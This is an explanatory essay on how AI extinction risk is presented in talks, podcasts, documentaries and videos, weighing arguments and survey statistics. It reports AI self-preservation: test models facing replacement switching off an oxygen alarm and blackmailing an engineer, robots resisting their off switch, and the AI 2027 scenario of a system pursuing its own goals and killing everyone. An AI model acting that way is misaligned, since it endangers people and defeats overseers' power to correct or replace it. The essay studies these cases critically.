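With more time, a guest can fit an explanation to the audience. On Bankless, Yudkowsky explained superintelligence to cryptocurrency investors by starting with market prices. An ordinary investor can't reliably predict next week's price of Microsoft shares better than the market does, because the current price already reflects what that investor knows. He called the price "efficient" relative to the investor, meaning it can be wrong, but not in a way the investor can spot. He argued that a superintelligence would have this advantage over all of humanity, in choosing actions as well as in making predictions. Anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken.

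When asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself, he answered "zero", because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He hoped that progress would stall for ten years but did not expect it to.

He then described a catastrophe in more detail than he later did at TED. In his scenario, an AI emails instructions to laboratories that make proteins to order and pays someone to mix the proteins. The mixture builds microscopic machines that reproduce using sunlight and air, and a few days later everyone on Earth dies in the same second. Each step depends on claims about biology and engineering that a specialist could have questioned, but neither host was a specialist. Adams said in his introduction that he didn't "know enough to fully disagree with anything he's saying".

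Adams had just explained that he couldn't judge Yudkowsky's argument. He nevertheless told listeners not to continue unless they were ready for an existential crisis, and compared Yudkowsky's honesty to that of a doctor telling a patient that an illness is terminal. Listeners who trust Adams might reasonably take his distress as a sign that the argument is sound.

Audiences can feel a one-sided closeness to a host, which researchers call a parasocial attachment. The Reuters Institute interviewed 50 regular users of news podcasts in the United States, the UK and Norway, and some said watching a host made them feel more connected. One British participant said he cared about the host in other kinds of podcast, but only about the facts in news. The interviews help explain why a host's reaction might matter, but 50 people are too few to show how common these attachments are.

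Pew's larger survey gives little support to the idea that people generally trust podcasts more. Of those who get news from podcasts, 53% trust it about as much as news from elsewhere, 23% trust it more and 23% trust it less. Republicans (31%) were about twice as likely as Democrats (15%) to trust it more. But Pew asked about podcast news in general, and people may trust a host they have listened to for years much more.

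Hosts can also lend a guest credibility before the argument starts. In the *Sam Harris* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman introduced Harris as one of the most influential thinkers of our time and said a kind email from Harris had made him "feel special". Despite this admiration, he later questioned Harris's views on consciousness.

The scrutiny a claim gets depends heavily on the host's preparation. Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours looking for reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky argued against them. The show notes for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* point listeners to more than an hour of debate about the main reasons Patel still thought doom was unlikely. Bankless also invited Yudkowsky back for a question-and-answer episode, and one question in Bankless' *Transcript* is why people couldn't ask AI systems to help make AI safe.

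There appears to be no published content analysis of podcasts about AI risk, so it is unclear whether Bartlett's approach or Patel's is more typical. There is also no good evidence on how often these shows check guests' claims before release. The unsupported cyberattack figure was released in one interview, which isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

### Titles, excerpts and headlines

Many people come across only a podcast's title or a short extract, which tend to leave out the guest's caveats. According to the show notes for Hinton's interview on The Diary Of A CEO, the episode explains "why there's a real 20% chance" of human extinction and how speaking out got him "SILENCED". In the conversation, Hinton gave a range of 10 to 20% and called it a gut feeling. He told Bartlett that Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, but that people who work for a big company censor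 themselves. The episode's title includes the words "We've Already Lost Control!", although Hinton ended by saying there was still a chance of developing AI that won't want to take over.

The title of the Yampolskiy interview refers to "the only 5 jobs that will remain in 2030", and the show notes include a warning that AI will take 99% of jobs. Five days later, Burleigh (2025) reported the claim in the *Fortune* article *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over*. In the full headline, 99% became "all jobs", and people would also have 80 hours of free time a week. If Ruth saw only that headline, she might worry about her job in the school kitchen without knowing that the prediction came from one podcast guest, or what his reasons were.

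A paywall can also cut off a conversation before non-subscribers hear how to interpret an alarming result. In the free part of the 2025 Making Sense episode, Harris described a simulation in which Anthropic, an AI company, put an imaginary executive in a room with dangerously little oxygen. AI models facing replacement frequently switched off the room's alarms. Harris had just begun to discuss whether the models knew the situation was a test when the free part ended.

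### Sceptical guests

Eight episodes after Yudkowsky's appearance, Bankless hosted the economist Robin Hanson in *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. Hanson had debated Yudkowsky years earlier about how suddenly AI might overtake people. The episode's chapters cover whether AI would improve itself, whether it would act in its own interest, and what would happen if there were many AIs. These questions are central to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single system improves so fast that nothing else can stop it. If many systems of similar ability develop together, people and other AIs have more chance to notice a dangerous one and respond. Listeners who heard both episodes got a much better debate than TED's audience did.

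LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen have argued at length on Fridman's podcast that fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced. On Bartlett's podcast, Hinton, who disagrees with LeCun's view, described it in a few sentences.

Harris put a common sceptical argument to Yudkowsky and Soares. Evolution gave people the drive to survive and compete, but AI systems did not evolve, so there is no reason to think they would want to preserve themselves. Soares answered with Russell's coffee robot, this time avoiding a bus as it crosses a busy road. This is a good answer to the claim that only evolved creatures have reasons to survive. But a robot could avoid buses and still let its owner switch it off, and sceptics who expect engineers to build obedient systems rely on that difference.

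Soares also questioned how much control engineers have. He cited an early Microsoft chatbot that told a reporter it loved him and tried to break up his marriage, although nobody had programmed it to. This is evidence that training can produce results developers don't intend. LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether developers will be able to correct such behaviour in more capable systems, and the example is weaker evidence that they won't.

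Sceptics can also point to confident predictions that turned out wrong, and a long interview leaves time to revisit them. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He discusses that prediction for more than eight minutes in a later interview on the Big Technology podcast, according to VoiceRank's undated listing.

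## Documentaries and online videos about AI risk

Filmmakers can show audiences what a speaker or podcast guest has to describe. *Slaughterbots* (2017), a drama of about eight minutes, opens with a fictional company boss on stage, holding a palm-sized drone. The drone recognises a dummy's face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into its forehead. Fictional news reports then show swarms of these drones killing politicians and student activists. At the end, Stuart Russell, who had given his TED talk earlier that year, tells viewers that engineers could build such weapons by combining and shrinking existing technology. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, paid for the film, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons.

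Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies such weapons, objected to the story's assumptions that governments would mass-produce the drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and find no defence against them. Nobody in the film disputes these assumptions, so viewers see only how the weapon would work if all of them held.

The following April, Chris Paine released *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), a 78-minute documentary about the benefits and especially the dangers of AI. Paine interviewed researchers and entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, who warned that an AI dictator would never die. Musk also paid for the film to stream free over its opening weekend.

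Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* (2020) is about harms that had already happened. Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher, finds that face-analysis software doesn't detect her face until she puts on a white mask. Her tests of commercial systems show that they misidentify the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Kantayya also follows a Houston teacher fighting the rating an algorithm gave him, and campaigners in London who oppose police use of face recognition. Luccioni made a similar case in a TED talk three years later, but Kantayya had more time to follow the people affected.

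### Explainer channels and who pays for them

YouTube presenters had time to explain steps in the argument that TED speakers left out. Robert Miles, a British science communicator, became known for explaining AI safety on the channel Computerphile and started his own channel in 2017. In one Computerphile video, he describes an owner reaching for the stop button because a robot is about to crush a baby on its way to make tea.

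Like Russell's coffee robot, this one will resist being stopped if it scores points only for its errand. Miles shows why several obvious fixes don't solve the problem. If engineers gave the robot more points for being stopped, it would press the button itself and never make any tea. If making tea and being stopped are worth the same, it may still press the button, because that is quicker. Hiding the button works only until the robot finds out about it.

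Rational Animations, a channel that began in 2021, turns essays about AI and reasoning into cartoons. In one, based on an essay by Yudkowsky, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The building explodes, which gets her out but kills her.

AI in Context's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025) has had millions of views. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, spends about half an hour on *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, so that each generation of AI helps to build the next. China steals one of the models, and after that neither country wants to slow down. The company's engineers can no longer follow how their newest systems think, and one system starts designing its successor to serve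 its own goals. Staff find evidence of this, the news leaks, and a committee has to decide whether to continue.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and the AI systems gain people's trust, take over much of the economy and eventually kill everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the committee slows down and has engineers build systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. Floyd concludes that advanced AI could arrive soon and that companies and governments are not ready for it.

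Telling the argument as a story makes it easy to follow, but can make the outcome seem more likely than it is. Suppose a viewer gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Every extra detail lowers that figure, even if it makes the story more convincing. But many different sequences could end just as badly, so doubts about the stolen model are not a good reason to dismiss the danger.

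The money behind many of these works is public:

| Film or channel | Started or released | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | 2017 | Future of Life Institute |
| Robert Miles's channel | 2017 | Viewers' donations and grants from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | 2018 | Musk paid for the free opening weekend |
| Rational Animations | 2021 | Grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving |
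| AI in Context | 2025 | 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose largest funder has been Open Philanthropy |

Most of these funders already considered AI a serious risk before they funded the videos. That doesn't make the videos wrong, and anyone can check Miles's reasoning about the stop button without knowing who supports him. But a viewer who heard the same warning on two of these channels might think two groups had reached that view independently, when the same foundation had helped pay for both channels.

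### A father-to-be looks for answers

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) features many of the people from these talks, podcasts and videos, including Yudkowsky, Bengio, Kokotajlo and Tristan Harris. The idea for the film came from outside the film industry. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, the producer Daniel Kwan recalls that some men from Silicon Valley contacted him the week after his film *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won seven Oscars in 2023, and told him the technology was coming fast. Kwan and fellow producer Jonathan Wang recruited the team behind *Navalny*, the documentary for which Roher had won an Oscar that year.

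Roher at first said no, with an obscenity, according to *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026), an account of the film's premiere at the Sundance festival on 27 January. The team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people and filmed more than 40.

Roher is the main character as well as a director. He and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, are expecting their first child, and he wants to know what sort of world the child will live in. He first interviews people who expect disaster. When he asks Yudkowsky about the collapse of humanity, Yudkowsky corrects him and predicts "the abrupt extermination", as quoted in Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI*. Harris says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school.

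Lindy then tells Roher she needs him to find some hope, so he turns to the optimists. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis promises patient tutors for every child, better health care, longer lives and cheaper food. Roher next looks for people who can help him find a way between the two extremes. The film's critical voices include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that deepfakes will destroy the trust democracy depends on, and the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks both camps are describing imaginary technology.

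Roher interviews the heads of the AI companies last, having decided that they hold the power. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed to talk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not take part, and Musk agreed but never came. Altman tells Roher that he isn't scared, and that he is expecting a child too. Amodei compares AI to a train and says that anyone who steps in front of it is "just going to get squished", as reported by Liedtke (2026) in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk*. This is a strange thing for Amodei to say, because he runs one of the companies building AI and has more control over it than almost anyone watching.

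These meetings did not reassure Roher, who says in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* that the company heads lack clarity themselves and "can't make you feel better".

### How editing changes an argument

Tyrell told TheWrap that a film of experts talking for 90 minutes would lose many viewers, so he and Roher put scenes from Roher's life between the explanations. They also used drawings and stop-motion puppets. The filmmakers show a panic attack by flicking rapidly through Roher's drawings. In POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Tyrell describes this as a good way to illustrate an existential crisis. A composer can add to the effect by making a pause sound ominous, while TED speakers have to create most of that feeling with their own words.

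Editors also decide which answers audiences hear side by side. In *The AI Doc*, Roher asks people in both camps whether anyone should be having children. Yudkowsky advises against it, while Diamandis thinks there has never been a better time. Fox News' *'The AI Doc' Review* calls this contrast one of the film's most jarring moments.

Editors can change which views in a film look moderate without changing a word anyone said. Showing Yudkowsky next to Diamandis makes them look like opposite extremes, and a worried father looks sensible for ending up between them. If the editors had followed Yudkowsky with Bengio instead, Yudkowsky's answer might have seemed like a bleaker version of a worry that other scientists share. If they had shown Yudkowsky and Diamandis together and then cut to Bender, the two men would have looked like allies, since both expect AI to become enormously powerful and she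 doesn't.

Documentaries can also make one set of interviews look like several. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, a critique written soon after the premiere of Roher's film, Muldowney and Bender (2026) point out that Roher presents the people he consults after the optimists as a new group, yet many of the clips come from interviews that viewers have already seen. Audiences may think he is getting independent opinions when some come from the same people as before.

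Roher's reactions on screen affect how viewers take a claim. Nonfics' favourable review, *The AI Doc*, notes that he constantly cuts back to himself and argues that this makes him easy to identify with. He is speechless after a story about an AI that blackmailed an engineer over an affair when it was going to be replaced. Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such moments as "played for full impending-doom dramatic effect".

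The best-known case of this kind comes from a test by Anthropic, in which the engineer and the affair were fictional. Researchers gave a model invented company emails and deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. Metro Weekly, Silverstein and an Associated Press article in Newsday all mention the blackmail without mentioning that it happened in a test. The film may have explained this, but their readers could easily think that an AI had blackmailed a real person.

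### What the makers wanted viewers to do

Roher calls himself a stand-in for ordinary people and describes the film as a "first date" with AI. Ted Tremper, another producer, told Newsday that the film assumes no knowledge of AI, and that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it. Kwan expected details about AI's capabilities to become outdated, so the producers concentrated on the economic, political and ideological pressures behind the technology. Wang thinks asking whether AI is good or bad is a mistake because it is both, and blames the race to release it as fast as possible.

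The word "apocaloptimist" expresses a similar view. Roher expects AI to bring both disaster and great benefits, and thinks people can still steer it towards the benefits. Tyrell was blunter, telling Bui in *Could AI Make This Documentary?* that he believes in the technology but not in the companies.

The film ends with a call to action. Roher and Tyrell want viewers to think about what they have seen and act on it, and they ask for more transparency and oversight. Roher told Bui that he pays for products from companies whose values he shares and votes for politicians who take the issue seriously. These steps are modest, but Ruth could take them, whereas Hinton had suggested little to Bartlett's listeners beyond putting pressure on governments.

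Viewers who want more specific advice can get it from organisations with people in the film. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin, who also appears. Under the heading "what now?", Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide, a report with seven principles for laws, product design and social norms, and a movement to join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a post for people who had just seen the film and had questions. Neither organisation takes a middle position between the two camps, as Roher may do.

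Harris told Newsday that he hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change or *The Social Dilemma*, in which he also appeared, did for social media. He said he had no financial stake in its success.

By October 2026, Roher sounded less settled. AI systems had been involved in several hacks and other incidents since the film came out, and he said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that he was "really scared" and struggling to separate what he had learned from the rest of his life.

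### What reviewers thought

On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of 57 critics reviewed the film positively. Book and Film Globe gave it four stars out of five and recommended it as an entry point for people of all ages, though the reviewer found its animations sugary and warned that less charitable viewers would be irritated.

Even favourable reviewers admitted that Roher's *The AI Doc* has little to teach people who follow the subject. Nonfics found almost nothing in it that would surprise them. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* agrees, but argues that Roher made the film for people who use ChatGPT occasionally and don't know why it is controversial. Engadget also wanted more from Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher and prominent critic of the AI industry, who appears only briefly.

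Muldowney and Bender raise a more serious objection. Bender agreed to be interviewed because she thought Roher wanted to help audiences make sense of the debate, but she came away thinking he had checked nothing. One interviewee says, unchallenged, that AI generates images "from scratch", although image generators depend on huge collections of existing pictures. Another says AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe.

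Bender is not a neutral judge, since she co-wrote a book attacking AI hype and recommends a rival documentary in which she appears. But these examples don't depend on her opinion of AI.

They also weaken the best defence of Roher's approach. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) concedes that hearing both sides can look noncommittal, but argues that it reflects how uncertain everyone is. That uncertainty is a good reason not to choose between Yudkowsky and Diamandis on what AI will do in 2040, but it doesn't excuse letting an interviewee misdescribe how today's image generators work, since Roher could have checked that with one of his other 40 interviewees.

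Other critics think the film helps the companies it questions. Alix Dunn, who hosts the podcast Computer Says Maybe, said it felt like industry propaganda because it swings between two stories the industry tells about itself, extinction and salvation. Paraphrasing a magazine article, she also said the companies' press offices had offered interviews because they liked the filmmakers' approach. Tremper gives a less damning account, saying he sent more than 80 emails, got six replies and spent years building trust. Both accounts could be true, since press offices rarely offer their chief executive to someone they expect to be hostile.

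In May, four professors discussed the film after a screening at Dartmouth College. According to Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices*, the panel agreed that the film amplifies hype and anxiety, which benefit AI companies by attracting investment and customers. Panellist Susan Brison asked why the film included so little about growing inequality. The panel's claim about investment is plausible but hard to test, and Engadget's reviewer thought the film might instead lead more people to question whether AI is worth having.

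The rival documentary, Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), premiered at Sundance a day earlier. Veatch began it after joining a group of artists who were testing an OpenAI video generator. One artist found that the generator kept her braids and clothes but repeatedly turned her skin white. Veatch complained to OpenAI and was unhappy with the response. Her film traces ideas about machine intelligence back to eugenics. She left out the company heads because she wouldn't trust a story that featured them.

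Her approach avoids giving powerful people a platform, but it also keeps viewers from hearing the companies answer her charges. Bui, who is sceptical of AI, thought other sceptics would probably leave either film with their views unchanged.

### Cinemas and streaming

*The AI Doc* reached a small audience in cinemas. Focus Features, part of Universal, bought worldwide rights in 2024 and opened the film in 786 US cinemas on 27 March 2026. According to The Numbers, it took $646,020 in its opening weekend, or $822 per cinema. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the film had made $1,271,825 in the United States by the end of its two-week run. If tickets cost about $12 each, the film had a little over 100,000 admissions in total and fewer than 70 per cinema in its opening weekend.

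Far more people could watch *The AI Doc* at home than in cinemas. It became available to rent or buy online on 14 April and reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May (When to Stream, *THE AI DOC*, 2026). Netflix scheduled it for US subscribers for ten months from 15 September (Moore, *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’*, 2026). Subscribers to either service can try a film without buying a ticket, so streaming, which box-office figures don't cover, may have brought in viewers who were less interested in AI than cinemagoers were.

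## The dilemma at the centre of these presentations

*The AI Doc* contrasts AI's promise with its peril, but ten years earlier Sam Harris's TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, presented two bad options. Harris asked the audience to imagine standing in front of two doors. Behind the first, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines. He thought AI was so valuable that only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid strike could stop them for good, and that event would almost by definition be the worst thing that had ever happened. Behind the second, the machines keep improving until they are smarter than people and begin to improve themselves. The talk has had at least 5 million views.

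### Sam Harris's argument in seven steps

Harris told anyone who doubted that superintelligence was coming to find a mistake in one of three assumptions. These were that intelligence is a matter of processing information in physical systems, that people will continue to improve their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. As Davey (2016) put it in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, accepting the three assumptions is enough to recognise that superintelligent AI is inevitable. But a prediction about how clever machines will become isn't yet a prediction of disaster. Harris needed further steps for that, and the whole argument runs as follows:

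1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems, so a machine could think flexibly across many subjects, as people do.
2. People will keep improving their machines unless a catastrophe stops them.
3. Human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible.
4. Machines will therefore eventually become much more intelligent than people.
5. Those machines will improve themselves, perhaps too fast for people to control.
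6. If their goals differ even slightly from ours, they could destroy us.
7. Continuing to build AI therefore puts humanity in grave danger, and the only alternative is a catastrophe that ends progress.

Step 1 is easy to accept. Brains consist of atoms, and they manage to think.

Step 2 is a forecast about what people will choose. Harris pointed out that we want cures for Alzheimer's and cancer, and a better understanding of economics and the climate. That desire is a good reason to expect work on AI to continue, but a weaker reason to expect people to build a machine that outdoes them at everything, because a program that helps design drugs doesn't need to run companies or plan wars.

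To support step 3, Harris imagined a line of intelligence with the mathematician John von Neumann at one end, the rest of us a little further along, and then a chicken. He thought the line probably extends far beyond von Neumann. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution, limited to brains that fit inside a skull, had already reached the maximum.

Step 4 doesn't quite follow from the first three, because machines could improve every year forever without catching up with people. They might reach half of human ability, then three quarters, then seven eighths, and so on. Harris said the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress will get us there in the end, but that is true only if the gains don't keep shrinking like this. Since computers have already passed people at many narrow tasks, human ability is unlikely to be a natural ceiling, and many researchers expect machines to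 exceed it. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059.

### Twenty thousand years in a week

Harris supported step 5 with a calculation about speed. He said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so an AI no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would think about a million times faster than they do. In one week it would do a million weeks of work, or about 19,200 years, which he rounded to 20,000. By the same reasoning, a company six months ahead of its competitors would be 500,000 years ahead.

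The multiplication is right, but it assumes that a machine's thinking speeds up as much as its components. A computer may need billions of operations to do what a brain does in a few steps. Research also involves waiting. Suppose a project takes people nine months of thinking and one month of laboratory experiments. A machine that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for the experiments, so it finishes in just over a month, only about ten times faster than people.

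Step 5 also depends on the "intelligence explosion", an idea Harris credited to the mathematician I. J. Good, in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly than the last. AI Impacts asked researchers about a version of this argument, in which AI doing nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those researchers, 54% thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct, and 46% thought it unlikely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading figures from AI companies and universities, found that researchers were still divided.

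By then some AI systems could propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that made them better at making further changes. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts this in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, but argues that it does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He is right, but Harris's argument doesn't depend on such an acceleration. If machines took thirty years rather than three to become far more capable than people, people would have more time to prepare but would still have to control the machines.

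### Ants and other obstacles

For step 6, Harris compared people's relationship with superintelligence to ants' relationship with people. We don't hate ants, and we sometimes take care not to step on them, but we destroy them without a qualm when they are in the way of a new building.

The ant analogy illustrates well how indifference can kill, but it is a poor guide to extinction because builders clear ants only from building sites and leave the rest of the world's ants alone. To threaten everyone, an AI would need a goal that conflicted with people everywhere, such as one that used up all the available land or energy. Harris's claim that the "slightest divergence" in goals could destroy us is also too strong. People's goals often differ, and they usually survive because nobody can overpower everybody else. A small difference becomes deadly when one side has that power and the other can't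 correct it, which is why Russell wanted a robot that would not disable its off switch.

Other critics doubt that software could kill everyone even if it tried. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a PhD in microbiology, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he points out that temperature, sequence and surroundings all have to be right or the attempt fails. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Xing's objection suggests that the disaster would be harder to bring about, but doesn't rule it out.

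Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in the same article that scientific claims must be open to disproof. The prediction of extinction meets that standard poorly, because nobody would survive to confirm it. But researchers can test several steps in the argument for it, such as whether AI systems resist oversight and how much they speed up their own development.

Harris also responded to AI researchers who thought superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. One had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris replied that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so a distant date is reassuring only if the safety work will be finished by then. He borrowed an example from Russell: if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in 50 years, we would not wait until year 49 to prepare.

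Even a perfectly obedient machine worried him. It could do almost all physical and intellectual work, and unless its owners shared the proceeds, a few trillionaires might prosper while everyone else starved. Rival governments might go to war over a rumour that a company in Silicon Valley was about to switch it on. Solving the technical problem of obedience would therefore leave a political one, which Tristan Harris later made his main subject.

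### From *The Social Dilemma* to *The A.I. Dilemma*

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. In March 2023 he and Aza Raskin released *The A.I. Dilemma*, a presentation they had given to executives, officials and journalists in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder, introduced them and said *The Social Dilemma* had reached 100 million people.

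Harris and Raskin based their argument on three rules. A new technology creates new responsibilities, as mass-produced cameras led to a right to privacy. If the technology gives people power, it starts a race. If the people racing don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy.

Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because a simple AI chooses what each user sees next. Its designers had only wanted to keep people's attention, they said, but the result was addiction, polarisation, fake news and a breakdown of democracy. Systems such as ChatGPT, which create content rather than choosing it, were the "second contact". By the time people understood the harms of social media, children's friendships, journalism and elections all depended on it, and regulation had become very difficult. Harris and Raskin wanted governments and companies to act on the newer systems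 before society depended on them too.

The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt disputes the first half of this story. In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she argues that both presentations treat technology as the cause of social problems when the research is inconclusive. She also complains that *The Social Dilemma* portrayed the algorithms as three men in a control room, which made the software seem deliberately malicious. If she is right about the research, social media can't be cited as a proven first disaster. The point about timing still holds because, however much harm a product does, it is harder to restrict once people have built their lives and businesses around it.

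Their evidence for a race was more concrete. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was putting a chatbot in the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had added one to an app popular with teenagers. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl and told Snapchat's chatbot about a planned trip with a man 18 years older. It responded with encouragement instead of a warning. One conversation can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that Snapchat released the chatbot before testing it properly.

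Harris and Raskin said they hadn't come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI smarter than people improves itself and kills everyone. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task. Yet they had opened with a statistic about human extinction and returned to it near the end. The presentation's podcast page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the statistic as the first takeaway. A viewer could easily conclude that the researchers feared the chatbots in the taskbar would kill everyone.

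### Half of AI researchers

Harris's presentation included the statistic that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI. He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

The number comes from the survey AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022. The organisation contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. Only a random subset saw each question about extinction. In one, respondents estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more.

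Weiss-Blatt found in the survey's public data that 162 people had answered this question. Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, she says only 81 gave a probability of 10% or more, and she calls it quite a stretch to present 81 people, some of them students, as half of all AI researchers. She also objects that the question gives no timeframe and that "disempowerment" is vague. She criticises the survey's backers because AI Impacts received its funds through MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and from other organisations already worried about AI.

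The low response rate is a bigger problem than the small number of respondents, because people who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer questions about it. If the 162 people were a random sample of AI researchers, a result of 50% would usually be within about eight percentage points of the true figure, however many researchers there were. The funding is a fair reason to check how AI Impacts chose its questions, but Weiss-Blatt could do her analysis only because AI Impacts had published the data.

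AI Impacts also asked a different random subset of the survey's respondents about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason. Their median answer was 5%, lower than the 10% for one specific cause. As AI Impacts acknowledges, the chance of a disaster from all causes can't be lower than the chance from one of them. The two groups may have differed by chance, or mentioning a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Either way, the survey doesn't measure the risk as precisely as "10%" suggests.

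Harris and Raskin also left out the words about disempowerment. A future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs would count towards the researchers' 10%, but the plane analogy covers only deaths.

In an interview from the same month, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, the broadcaster Lester Holt used a more accurate version of the claim. He said nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the answers to a separate question, on which 48% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more and 25% gave zero. Respondents had to assume that there would one day be machines able to outperform workers at every task. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the next survey partly because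 of assumptions like this one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many questions came from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust her methods are. She accepts that her team's terse description of the 2022 survey may have been partly to blame. Her later surveys reached many more people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the wider question in the 2023 survey, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across the four wordings AI Impacts tried that year, between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more.

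The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts only published the results in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania. About a tenth of the researchers contacted responded.

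| Survey | Danger asked about | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Inability to control AI | 162 | 10% |
| 2022 | AI in general | 149 | 5% |
| 2023 | AI in general | 1,321 | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI in general | 1,489 | 10% |

Harris and Raskin's claim therefore has better support now than when they made it, provided that "AI researchers" becomes "AI researchers who answered the survey" and "extinct" becomes "extinct or permanently disempowered". It is uncertain how much the first correction matters. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. The share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment would then fall from 40% in the survey to about 20% among everyone invited, which is still a large share.

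The comparison with a plane is more misleading than the number. Aircraft engineers have decades of crash records and a plane they can test, while AI researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist. The researchers also saw large possible benefits, and in 2022 they gave an average chance of 24% to an extremely good long-run outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. But the comparison does show that the people building AI are exposing others to a risk they never agreed to take.

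The 10% figure has since spread beyond the survey. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's AI systems follow human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary at the top changes "within the next decade" to "this decade". Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate, and it is a stronger claim than the survey's because it has a deadline and doesn't include disempowerment.

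### Chaos, dystopia and a narrow path

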